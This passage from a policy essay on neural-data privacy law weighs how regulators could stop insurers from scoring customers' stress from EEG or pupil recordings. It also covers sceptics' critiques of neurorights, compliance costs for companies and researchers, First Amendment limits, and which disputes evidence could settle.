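The insurance customers might never find out that anyone had scored them. A buyer can see that a headband has electrodes, and a researcher can often check whether its app uploads data. But the audits of VR apps described earlier could not observe what companies computed on their own servers. A company might store a stress score in a database under a label that doesn't reveal what it measures, such as "segment 4".

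Target gave shoppers pregnancy scores without their knowledge, and the public learned of the scores because a Target statistician had talked to a journalist. A law against inferring pregnancy would have been hard to enforce without such a source.

An insurer could also avoid making an explicit inference by training a program to predict claims directly from pupil recordings. Stressed people might then pay more, even though the program never produces a stress score for an inspector to find. The law could close this loophole by forbidding insurers from using pupil recordings to set prices, but it would then be restricting a type of data again, rather than an inference.

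Regulators can investigate by demanding a company's documents, and the law could require an insurer to show which data it used to set a price. From January 2027, Delaware will let customers see inferences about themselves. The FTC has made one company delete models trained on users' photos. These powers help most when a regulator already has a reason to look at a particular company.

Limits on collecting data are easier to check than limits on using it, but they address the harm less directly. A law can combine the two. The US Genetic Information Nondiscrimination Act of 2008 covers a specific type of data and forbids health insurers and employers to use it for certain decisions. A similar law could bar insurers from using bodily signals to set prices, without restricting how games use the same signals.

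### Is the danger exaggerated?

Shen (2013) warned of a "mental privacy panic", in which commentators say that powerful mind-reading is close and then suggest that the state will use it. The warning predates recent progress with implants and large scanners, but it still applies to claims that today's headbands can read thoughts.

In *Brain Data in Context*, Susser and Cabrera (2023) argue more broadly that a brain recording reveals little about someone's mental life without other information to interpret it. They also question whether neural data are unusually direct, since software filters and processes them before anyone can read them. Genetic data are arguably just as intimate, and their future uses just as uncertain. Susser and Cabrera conclude that neurotechnology raises serious privacy concerns, but that for now these are no different from those raised by gene sequencing or online surveillance.

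They prefer Helen Nissenbaum's theory of contextual integrity, under which a flow of information is acceptable if it follows the norms of the setting it came from. A patient expects a neurologist to see their EEG, but someone using a meditation app doesn't expect an insurer to see their stress score. Under this theory, selling any of the three customers' scores is wrong for the same reason, and no new right to mental privacy is needed.

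*Neurorights in the Constitution* describes three errors that the legal scholar Christoph Bublitz sees behind neurorights: explaining the whole self by the brain (neuroessentialism), treating brain data as unlike any other data (neuroexceptionalism), and overstating what devices can do (neurohype). Bublitz also calls Chile's reforms "vague and premature". Yuste told Spichak that some criticism of neurorights is "poorly informed", and *Mental privacy* itself warns against alarmism and regulatory overreach.

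The stress example partly supports the sceptics. Three EEG models did no better than guessing at detecting chronic stress in new people, whereas pupils reliably widen with arousal, even if the cause is unclear. A neural-data law could therefore protect EEG data but leave out pupil data, which currently reveals more about stress. But the sceptics' comparison with genetic data is a poor argument for leaving brain data unprotected, because many countries already give genetic data special protection.

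Susser and Cabrera also worry that a focus on the brain will weaken efforts to pass stronger general privacy laws. It could also help those efforts. Neural-data bills have passed almost unanimously, while the broader wording in Colorado's bill attracted lobbying, so a narrow law may be the one that legislators can pass. Delaware combined protection for neural data with a wider rule on inferences, so the two can advance together, but one state is little evidence of a trend.

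### Costs to companies and researchers

A company that sells a headband nationwide has to work out which states' definitions cover it. Antonopoulos, in *Neural data as the newest frontier in data privacy*, says new rules often raise more questions for practitioners than they answer. Muñoz worries that university researchers may find that a shared dataset contains neural data under some states' laws but not others.

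Szoszkiewicz and Yuste suggest two ways to protect users while keeping their recordings useful for research. One is to treat every consumer neurotechnology product as a medical device, which would bring its data under medical rules. The rule would be clear, but a company might drop EEG from a cheap meditation headband rather than seek approval. The other, "data solidarity", would treat neural data as a shared resource, give contributors a share of the benefits, and provide public support for valuable research. This fits medical studies better than a company's private product development.

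Rules based on harm and risk would spare low-risk research but leave companies less certain about what the law covers. It is easier for a small company to find out whether its product measures brain activity than to predict every harm a focus score could cause. Regulators could reduce this uncertainty by publishing lists of high-risk uses, such as insurance and hiring.

Yaeger (2026) warns that US state neural-privacy laws may conflict with the First Amendment's protection of free speech or be overridden by federal law. In *Sorrell v. IMS Health* (2011), the Supreme Court struck down a Vermont law that restricted the sale and use of doctors' prescribing records for marketing. A company might argue that a ban on drawing conclusions from data it lawfully holds restricts speech even more directly. Rules on what an insurer may charge or whom an employer may dismiss regulate conduct, so they would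 probably be easier to defend.

### Which disagreements evidence could settle

Whether EEG data deserves stricter rules than pupil or voice data depends partly on what each can reveal. Researchers could test this by recording all three from the same people at the same time, then comparing how well each predicts stress in people whose data wasn't used for training. If EEG predicted stress best, that would strengthen the case for putting it in a special category. Regulators could also test part of the enforcement question by planting known inferences in a test company's systems and counting how many their inspectors find.

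No experiment can show whether a company wrongs someone by inferring their stress, telling nobody and deleting the result. A supporter of mental privacy can argue that it does, because the company intruded on something the person had kept to themselves. That argument is much weaker under a rule based on harm. People who agree on all the evidence can also disagree about whether to give up a useful product to avoid a small chance of serious misuse.

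The two views also differ when the score is wrong. A headband customer who was actually calm still pays the higher premium, but it is harder to say that the company invaded their mental privacy, because it learned nothing true about their mind.
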